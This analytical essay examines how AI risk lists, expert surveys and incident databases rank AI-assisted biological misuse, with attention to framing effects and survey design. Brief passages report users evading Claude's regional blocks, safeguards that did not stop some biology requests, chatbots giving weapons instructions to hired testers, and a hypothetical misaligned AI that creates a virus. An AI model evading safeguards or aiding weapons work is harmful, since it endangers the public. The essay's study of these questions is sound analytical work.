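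A related effect occurs when nothing is missing but the descriptions differ in detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. In one experiment, participants gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the components separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

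By this account, "biological misuse" should seem less likely than "an attack with a pathogen by a state, a terrorist group or a lone scientist", even though the second description adds no new possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues' invented story similarly spells out misuse, but at greater length, with a startup, a leak and an extremist group. A catalog that divides unfair treatment into hiring, lending and policing should also make unfair treatment seem more likely. Experience doesn't obviously prevent this effect. When researchers tested 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people, spelling out how somebody could have left the search area raised the men's estimates of how likely this was to have happened.

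Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is stronger for judgments of probability than for judgments of frequency. This makes estimates of biological misuse more susceptible to it than estimates of harms with a long record. People can estimate a frequency from past hiring decisions, but most estimates of an AI-assisted pandemic have to be probabilities of something that has not happened.

These results concern likelihood. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found a comparable effect for importance, which is closer to severity. Decision analysts often divide a choice into objectives, divide those into more detailed attributes, and ask people how much each should count. Weber and colleagues always used three objectives but described them with three to six attributes. People gave significantly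 more weight to the parts described in more detail.

For AI policy, the three objectives might be protecting lives, treating people fairly and protecting privacy. If a questionnaire has one item for lives and four for fairness, fairness will probably get more total weight than if each objective had one item, even though nobody has learned anything new about fairness. Weber and colleagues found this bias with several methods, but it was somewhat smaller when they derived the weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighted each attribute separately. This is a reason to ask people to compare complete scenarios, such as a pandemic with a given death toll and ten years of biased lending, rather than score headings.

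### Biology as one of 4, 12 or 24 categories

The researchers disagree about why this happens. Weber and colleagues thought that detail makes an attribute more salient, and Slovic and colleagues similarly thought that people overlook missing branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that such explanations are not enough. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust toward what they believe, but stop too soon. They call the result partition dependence because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided.

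In five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was smaller in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses the idea as a weighted average of real belief and an equal share. In a simple version, with n categories:

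judged share = w × (share the rater believes) + (1 − w) × (1 ÷ n)

Here w runs from 0, for a rater who gives every category an equal share, to 1, for a rater whom the categories don't influence. Suppose a rater believes biological misuse accounts for 30% of the expected harm from AI. Three questionnaires cover the same harms but divide them into 4, 12 or 24 categories, with biological misuse always in its own category.

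| Number of categories | Equal share | Judged share, novice (w = 0.2) | Judged share, informed rater (w = 0.5) | Judged share, specialist (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 26.0% | 27.5% | 29.0% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 12.7% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| 24 | 4.2% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.8% |

The values of w are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A novice would report about a third as large a share with the 24-category questionnaire as with the four-category one. Most of the difference appears between 4 and 12 categories, so going from NIST's 12 risks to the repository's 24 subdomains would matter less than going from a company's short list to either.

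The pull can also raise an estimate. An informed rater who believes that biology accounts for only 2% of expected harm would report 3.1% with 24 categories and 13.5% with four. A short list inflates the estimate for every risk that a rater considers small. A psychological mechanism therefore supports both the suspicion that catastrophe-focused lists exaggerate biological misuse and the suspicion that catalogs understate it.

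The effect is probably smaller in practice than the early experiments suggested. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that the wording of a question could change the number of possibilities people had in mind. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, and "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. In one of their studies, participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the first kind of wording and 23% with the second.

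In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans, registering their methods in advance. They judged the replication mostly successful but found weaker effects. One of the weather-style questions and the only study of actual choices gave no consistent support. In the original choice study, 23% of people had chosen the riskier option with one wording and 11% with the other. The evidence that categories shift judgments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shift this kind of decision.

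A catalog's headings may affect how its readers divide money. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people who divide funds among beneficiaries tend to spread them over whatever groups they see. The effect was weaker in people with relevant experience or strong preferences. A foundation that used a catalog's headings to divide its AI budget would be at risk of doing the same, particularly if its staff had no firm views about which risks mattered most.

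Partition dependence is mainly a problem when shares have to add up to a fixed total. A panel that rates each risk separately from 1 to 10 can give every risk a 9, so it has less reason to start from equal shares. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated the severity of subdomains they knew about and also chose three top concerns from all 24. Choosing three is closer to the task in the experiments on partition dependence.

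Separate ratings are also affected by the form of the question. Slovic and colleagues describe a test by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which four groups judged how deadly various illnesses were. The true figure for tuberculosis was 1,535 deaths per 100,000 patients, but people who estimated that number directly gave a typical answer of 852. Those who estimated how many patients survive for each one who dies gave answers equivalent to 188, while those who were told how many patients had died and estimated how many had survived gave answers equivalent to 8,520, about 45 times as high.

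These experiments concern which categories people see, how finely those categories divide the subject and how questions about them are worded. None shows that readers give extra weight to the first item in a list. The item in first place is what readers notice most easily in catastrophe-focused lists, but its position may influence them less than the omission of 20 other subjects.

### The charge of crowding out present harms

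Critics of catastrophe-focused writing object to its effect on public attention. A commentary in The Wire Science considers the danger from a hostile AI low and finds it suspicious that the people warning of disaster are those who build AI and profit from it, writing that "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". It suggests that one reason they do this is that warning about a hypothetical threat "requires far less sacrifice" than dealing with the harms and burdens that AI already imposes.

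Other critics make the case without assuming that anyone is insincere. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap", in which documented social, political, economic and environmental harms get less attention than they should.

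The first version applies poorly to biological misuse. The commentary doubts that machine-learning models could develop hostile intentions, but in a biological attack people supply the intentions. The visibility argument applies to biology as much as to anything else, since a regulator has less time for biased lending when it works on engineered pandemics.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the criticism into steps and questions several of them. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. The paper responds that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms, and that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It grants that technology executives could distract from present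 harms by resisting regulation while advocating self-regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether predictions of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, exposure to such predictions made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants consistently prioritized current problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

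*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the result as evidence that people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about others too. The post acknowledges that some causes displace others. It also notes that Hoes had described the catastrophic scenarios as "sci-fi doom", so any researcher bias would probably have favored the critics.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from tests of campaign messages. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of catastrophe hold the public's attention poorly, they are unlikely to be the main reason anyone neglects present harms.

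This is good evidence against the simplest form of the criticism, that frightened people forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about lists, because a survey that measures concern about present harms has to mention them, which reminds respondents of them. The students with the shortened fault tree went wrong because nobody reminded them of the ignition, and a legislator who reads only a list of four catastrophes gets no reminder of present harms either. A closer test would show one group a catastrophe-focused list and another a comprehensive catalog, then ask both to name, without prompting, the risks they would spend money on.

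Hoes and Gilardi also studied predictions about existential risk in general, and biological misuse might work differently. More importantly, they measured the attitudes of individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that this leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A safety institute with 50 staff has to decide what each of them works on, even though a person can worry about two things at once.

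Neither of the two institutional changes that look like crowding out is clear evidence of it. Bengio and colleagues dropped several everyday harms from their 2026 report partly to complement other bodies' work. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change because it opposed those topics politically, and it would probably have done so even if nobody had written about pandemics.

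More documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's governance map cover privacy and transparency than weapons, which is some evidence that several years of warnings about catastrophe haven't crowded out lawmakers' attention to everyday harms. But a count of documents doesn't show where the money and specialists went, which is what critics have most reason to worry about.

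## Surveys that ask experts to rate the severity of AI risks

The form of a list is only indirect evidence of how severe its authors consider a risk, so some researchers have asked experts directly. One study asked experts to rate the severity of all 24 subdomains in the MIT repository. The subdomain that includes biological weapons, which holds about 5% of the repository's entries, ranked at or near the top. But it also includes cyberattacks, and the experts' published comments on the subdomain are almost entirely about cyberattacks.

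### Three rounds of questions for 272 experts

In June 2026, Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the results of a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the others' answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a question.

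The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, the written comments, and AI-generated summaries of the comments. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their database and participants' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities. Only 12 people worked in government and nine at leading AI companies.

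Participants said which of the 24 subdomains they knew about, and rated severity only for those. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. The published results don't break down expertise within subdomains, so they don't show how many of the 84 were virologists and how many were computer security specialists.

Because a different group rated each risk, a comparison between two risks is also a comparison between two groups. If experts on weapons are more pessimistic than experts on privacy, that will raise the rating for weapons relative to privacy, even if everyone would agree on how the two risks compare.

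### A severity scale with five levels

The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democracy and privacy. The two areas that matter most for weapons are physical harm and financial loss:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
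| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

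Mean severity is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose an expert gives 5% to negligible harm, 10% to minor, 35% to substantial, 30% to severe and 20% to catastrophic. The mean is then:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.5

This average treats the levels as evenly spaced, although each step up represents a far larger increase in deaths than the one before. That is a drawback for judging pandemics, which are a concern mainly because they could reach the top level. For example, a hypothetical risk that is certain to cause severe harm, say 10,000 deaths, has a mean severity of 4. Another with a 75% chance of killing ten people and a 25% chance of killing 10 million has a lower mean, 3.5, but about 250 times the expected deaths. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than mean severity for assessing biological misuse.

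### Weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top

These are the five subdomains with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The 95% confidence intervals in parentheses show how much each mean might change with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

| Subdomain | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
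| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Below 10% |

The five risks have nearly the same mean severity, with only 0.05 points between the highest and the lowest. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that leads to unsafe systems, has the same mean severity as weapons and cyberattacks, but its chance of catastrophe is more than four points lower. The intervals overlap so much, however, that the exact order means little.

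The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12% in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of that scenario short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured faster software updates and another better pandemic surveillance. The nine-point drop therefore doesn't show whether experts consider biological attacks easy or hard to prevent.

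Saeri and colleagues also showed all 24 subdomains to every participant and asked which three most concerned them. Participants chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8% of participants), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). This question avoids the problem of different groups rating different risks, but weapons and cyberattacks led power centralization by fewer than ten people.

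If everyone had picked three of the 24 subdomains at random, each would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received 26.8%, more than twice that. This comparison depends on how the list divides the subject, as experiments on partition dependence would suggest. If the list had split this subdomain into three, for 26 in all, someone choosing three at random would have a 32% chance of picking at least one of the new ones, which is more than 26.8%. The finer list is no fairer, since other subdomains could be split too, but a broad category starts with an advantage.

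Despite these reservations, asking about severity changed the ranking considerably. By count share, weapons and cyberattacks rank behind six other subdomains of the repository. Unfair discrimination, the risk mentioned in the most source documents, is not in the top five for either severity or concern. How often a harm is listed is evidently a poor guide to how severe experts think it could become.

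### Biology's possible part of the 21%

The experts gave one set of probabilities for everything in the subdomain, from malware to nuclear weapons, so none of these figures is a rating of biological misuse alone.

Some limits on biology's part follow from arithmetic alone. Let b be the chance of a catastrophe from biological misuse and c the chance of one from anything else in the subdomain. Neither can exceed the total, and together they must at least add up to it:

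b ≤ 21%, c ≤ 21%, b + c ≥ 21%

The two probabilities can add up to more than 21% because both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same five years. The table shows what follows for an expert who gave exactly the average figure. The last column assumes that the two kinds are independent, so b = 1 − 0.79 ÷ (1 − c).

| Chance of catastrophe from everything else (c) | Lowest possible chance from biology | Chance from biology if independent |
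|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 16% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 11% | 12.2% |
| 15% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% |

Without an estimate of c, the figure for biological misuse could be anywhere from 0% to 21%, which covers almost every possible rank. At 21%, biological misuse would rank second, behind dangerous capabilities. At anything under 10%, it would rank below most of the other subdomains, because 18 of the 24 received at least 10%.

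There is reason to think c was large for some experts. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year, citing an estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The losses do not have to come from a single event, and at least one expert evidently added them up over the five years. This expert gave the catastrophic level as $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more.

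Anyone who reasons this way will consider a catastrophe in this subdomain almost certain, even without a biological attack. A few such raters could raise the average a lot. If ten of the 84 raters had put 100% on catastrophe for this reason, the other 74 would have averaged only about 10%. Nobody has published how many raters did this.

The scale puts $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 for each death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different areas of harm may not be equivalent. A low financial threshold also makes it easier for biological harms to count as catastrophic. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so an outbreak that did $100 billion of damage, less than 1% of that amount, would meet the threshold even if it killed few people. Even a precise value for b would therefore not give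 the probability that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people.

News coverage has blurred these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the full definition of a catastrophe, but opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the study to support a story about killer pathogens. It cites the 12% for dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" for weapons and mass harm, and correctly adds that help with chemical or biological weapons belongs to the top-ranked category. However, neither 12% is an estimate for pathogens. MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds to the confusion by shortening the subdomain's name to "weaponization" in a heading, which leaves out cyberattacks.

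### Cyberattacks in the experts' written reasons

The experts' comments give some idea of what they had in mind. The supplement prints three to five excerpts for most subdomains, including five for weapons and cyberattacks:

- One describes criminals adding AI to toolkits that they sell as services.
- One deals with the cost of cyberattacks, and is the source of the $20 billion figure.
- One discusses attacks on charities, such as the 2022 theft of data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people from the International Committee of the Red Cross.
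- One assigns responsibility for prevention, and mentions "bio and chem tooling" in a list of things that specialized AI systems might enable.
- One argues that AI agents will be able to overcome most digital defenses by the end of the five years.

Only four words in the five excerpted comments are about biology. Just one of the comments explains a severity rating, and it concerns the cost of cyberattacks. Elsewhere in the supplement, an expert who chose this subdomain as a top concern justified the choice by citing phishing and cloned voices, which fit better under the repository's separate subdomain for fraud.

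Biological risk is much more prominent in the excerpts for dangerous capabilities, where four of five mention it in some form. One expert fears that AI could help non-experts make existing weapons and help experts create new ones. Another writes that specialized biology models "pose massive CBRN risks if they advance". The other two mention bioengineering and CBRN help for novices in longer lists of dangers.

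Another example appears under misalignment, the subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals. An expert imagines an AI system that controls laboratory experiments and creates a virus while trying to solve a human problem. The virus leaks and kills everyone. This scenario may have raised the rating for misalignment, but it is not biological misuse.

Saeri and colleagues chose these excerpts partly because they reflected views that several experts shared, and partly for variety and clarity. If many of the 84 experts had written at length about engineered pandemics, one of the five excerpts would probably reflect that. But an expert can have a pandemic in mind and write about something else, especially when answering a question about which industries are vulnerable. The study's data are public, so a researcher could search all the comments.

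The comments may also have influenced the ratings. Experts read one another's reasons before the later rounds, so a discussion that was mostly about malware could have led them to judge the whole subdomain by its cyberattacks.

### Overlap, self-selection and disagreement

Saeri and colleagues classify a risk under weapons and cyberattacks rather than dangerous capabilities if a person has to use the AI system as a weapon. But they concede that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" categories.

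This overlap makes even the upper limit of 21% uncertain. An expert who thought of bioweapons as a dangerous capability may have left them out of the rating for weapons, while another may have counted them in both ratings. Adding the 21.0% and the 21.5% could therefore count the same attack twice.

Self-selection may also bias the results. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and those who specialize in one risk may worry about it most. Every participant could answer the top-three question for every risk, which addresses the effect of specialization but not the effect of who volunteered.

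The experts were also specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues point to research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven forecasting record. The results also suggest that the figures may be too high. If the 18 subdomains with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes in different subdomains are probably correlated. But then the subdomains must overlap a great deal, or the individual figures are inflated, or both.

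Most experts expected at least substantial harm from most risks, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found less agreement on risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than on those with precedents, such as cybercrime. The weapons subdomain includes both kinds. An average of 21% could come from 84 people who all said about 21%, or from a minority who were nearly certain and a majority who saw little danger.

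Another difficulty is determining how much risk AI adds. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post that announced the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. This seems especially relevant to cybercrime, where criminals may use AI for attacks they would have carried out without it. For biological weapons, the equivalent question is how much uplift AI provides, which the Delphi study did not cover.

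### Surveys with a separate question on biology

Other surveys have come closer to isolating biology. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the answers were collected in October 2023, before the current generation of models.

A random subset of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. One scenario was AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". Of these respondents, 73% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, tying it for third place with authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) ranked higher.

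When the scenarios are sorted by extreme concern alone, the one with engineered viruses drops to fifth, behind authoritarian control and economic inequality. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may be concerning because it is disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that they cannot tell from their results which reason respondents had. A respondent could sensibly express more concern about deepfakes, which they think are certain, than about an engineered pandemic, which could kill far more people but which they think is improbable.

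The scenario also covers non-biological threats, because viruses are only an example of a "powerful tool". None of the other ten scenarios is about cyberattacks, so respondents who worried about malware may have expressed that worry here. Still, the vivid example probably made most respondents think of biology, so the wording is closer to a question about biological misuse than the Delphi study's is.

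The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and other specialists between April and July 2026, and asked about biology separately. Of those who answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI worsens the problem of biological research that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, compared with 41% for chemistry. A third thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that somebody develops a bioweapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years.

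This is the clearest evidence in these surveys that experts rank biology above a related risk, and it supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for giving biological weapons more attention than other weapons. But it does not show where biology ranks among AI risks in general. In the survey's broader ranking of threats to US national security, 72% of respondents put "adversarial misuse" in their top three. That category could include biological attacks, cyberattacks and much else, so it does not isolate biology any more than the MIT subdomain does.

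One pair of questions allows a rough comparison with cyberattacks. Some 52% of respondents thought AI favored attackers over defenders in biology and chemistry, and 57% expected it to favor attackers in cybersecurity in the near term. Experts see little difference by this measure, but the questions covered only the balance between attack and defense, not the size of the harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) had a small sample and credits support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. People who work in national security are also likely to give weapons more weight than discrimination or job losses. That may reflect real knowledge of weapons, but a panel of labor economists would probably have different priorities.

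The wording and the available comparisons go a long way toward explaining where biology ends up:

| Survey | Item that includes biology | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, severity | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Probability of each level of harm, 2025–2030 | Among the top three of 24 on mean severity, second on chance of catastrophe |
| Delphi study, concern | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Three most concerning risks over five years | First of 24 |
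| Grace and colleagues | Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Concern deserved over 30 years | Joint third of 11, or fifth by extreme concern |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI and dual-use biology | Current level of concern | Well ahead of chemistry |

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, which avoided suggesting any categories. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked people in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer.

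Axios reports nearly the opposite from similar conversations with AI leaders. When it asked them privately which AI risk worries them most, almost all named a killer pathogen. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons. Axios doesn't say how many people it asked, and executives who discuss such letters with one another are hardly independent sources. They may know more than most academics about what unreleased models can do, but not necessarily about how hard it is to carry out a biological attack.

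In written answers to the Institute for Security and Technology, some national security specialists were alarmed that AI can already design pathogen genomes, while others insisted that producing and spreading a pathogen remains the real obstacle. The specialists also disagreed about whether small groups or states pose the greater threat.

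## AI-assisted biological misuse in incident records

Incident databases record actual events, and their ranking of harms is nearly the opposite of the one in the expert surveys. Most of their cases involve fraud, system failures or discrimination. Weapons and cyberattacks together make up less than 1% of the incidents in one detailed count, and the published cases include no AI-assisted biological attack known to have hurt anyone.

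### How a news story becomes a coded incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news stories, about harm involving AI. Members of the public and specialists submit reports, and editors review them and give each event an ID number. The OECD runs a separate monitor, and several other collections exist.

Incident databases have different entry rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions of an incident include potential harm that never happened and others exclude it, so a foiled plot could count in one database and not in another. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), describes chatbots that gave detailed instructions to expert scientists whom AI companies had hired to test the models. Tallying this entry as biological misuse would mean counting a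 safety test.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases into the MIT repository's subdomains. Mylius (2025) describes the process in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarizes the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and chooses a subdomain. It then rates the severity of each type of harm from a bare description, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

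The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a severity scale that, like the Delphi study's, has five levels and originally covered ten types of harm. It now covers 13, including psychological harm. For example, a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew has a score of 4 for direct physical harm.

These ratings are rough. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard.

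Coding errors hardly affect the comparison between fraud and discrimination, since each has over a hundred cases. They matter much more for weapons, where moving two incidents to another category could change the count by a third.

### A ranking by frequency

The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks down the 1,498 incidents in a June 2026 version by domain. Of these, 567 (38%) involved malicious actors, 314 were failures or limitations of AI systems, 243 were discrimination or toxic content, and 196 were misinformation. Most of the malicious-actor incidents are fraud, but the paper does not divide the domains into subdomains.

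An older coding on the AI Incident Database's website covers 988 incidents, 283 of them by malicious actors. Fraud accounts for 193 of those, and disinformation and surveillance for 84. That leaves about six for subdomain 4.2, which covers weapons and cyberattacks.

| Rank by frequency | Category | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
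| 2nd | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
| 3rd | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 12% |
| 4th | False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
| 5th | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | 9% |
| Lower | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) | About 6 | 0.6% |
| Within 4.2 | Biological misuse | 0 to 6 | 0.6% at most |

This coding uses an earlier version of the taxonomy, with 23 subdomains. The 17 not in the table share 232 incidents, or about 14 each, so the weapons and cyberattacks subdomain is well below average. The same subdomain appears in 60% of the repository's source documents and ranked at or near the top for severity in the Delphi study.

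The count for 4.2 may have grown since then. In a later version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributed 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents to fraud, leaving 97 for disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons combined. Even if all 97 belonged to 4.2, they would amount to less than a third of the number of fraud incidents.

The published counts aren't broken down below the subdomain level, so it is unclear how many of these cases involve biology. Some weapons cases clearly don't involve it. For example, *Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database concerns the reported use of a chatbot to research explosives before the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs.

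Recent additions to the database do not suggest a cluster of biological cases either. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest, scams and impersonation, has 27 incidents. None of the groups is about biology, although one includes chatbots' alleged role in planning shootings and stabbings.

Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of frequency. At least a dozen of the 148 incidents come from Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos there prompted a search for older cases. Searching court records for poisoning plots during those months would presumably have produced a different set of incidents.

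Weighting the incidents by severity would not correct the ranking. For direct harm, malicious content ranks first of ten and physical harm seventh on one of Giudici and colleagues' measures of how far ratings lean toward the upper end of the scale. An engineered pandemic would cause mostly physical harm, but it can't raise the physical harm score until it happens.

An older study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also relied on reported cases. It examined the tactics and likely motives of people involved in about 200 incidents of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The study is useful as a picture of early misuse, but the models of that period were far less capable than today's.

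### Biological cases in the companies' own reports

AI companies can see requests that newspapers never report. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025). The abuses Nimmo names are state repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. Nimmo found that the networks mostly added AI to old methods to work faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia.

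Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has a separate section on biology. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. It describes five cases:

| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's model, Claude, did | Effect of the safeguards |
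|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Helped edit research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Avian influenza | Helped plan studies and analyze data over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a collection of molecules and a system for designing new ones | Mostly did not intervene |
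| Several toxins | Helped with computer-based redesign and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

These are cases of potential misuse by working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. All five projects could have had medical uses, and the venom researcher's stated aims included new painkillers. Anthropic judged that its models gave the influenza researcher only limited uplift, mainly help with clerical work and study design.

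Anthropic's suspicions rest partly on what the users asked about and partly on their behavior. The users evaded Claude's regional blocks, and some had links to state or military institutions. But evading a regional block is weak evidence of a weapons program, since a vaccine researcher in the same country would have to do it too. The toxin researcher's request to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports is harder to explain innocently, though scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

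Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that the five cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat, but uses them to argue that companies should verify who is using their most capable biology models.

The clearest allegation of an actual attempt comes from India. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that in November 2025 police disrupted a plot in which a Hyderabad doctor allegedly tried to make the toxin ricin for an Islamic State affiliate. Alexe cites a private firm's assessment that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one AI chatbot for research. Investigators concluded that the doctor had not isolated the toxin.

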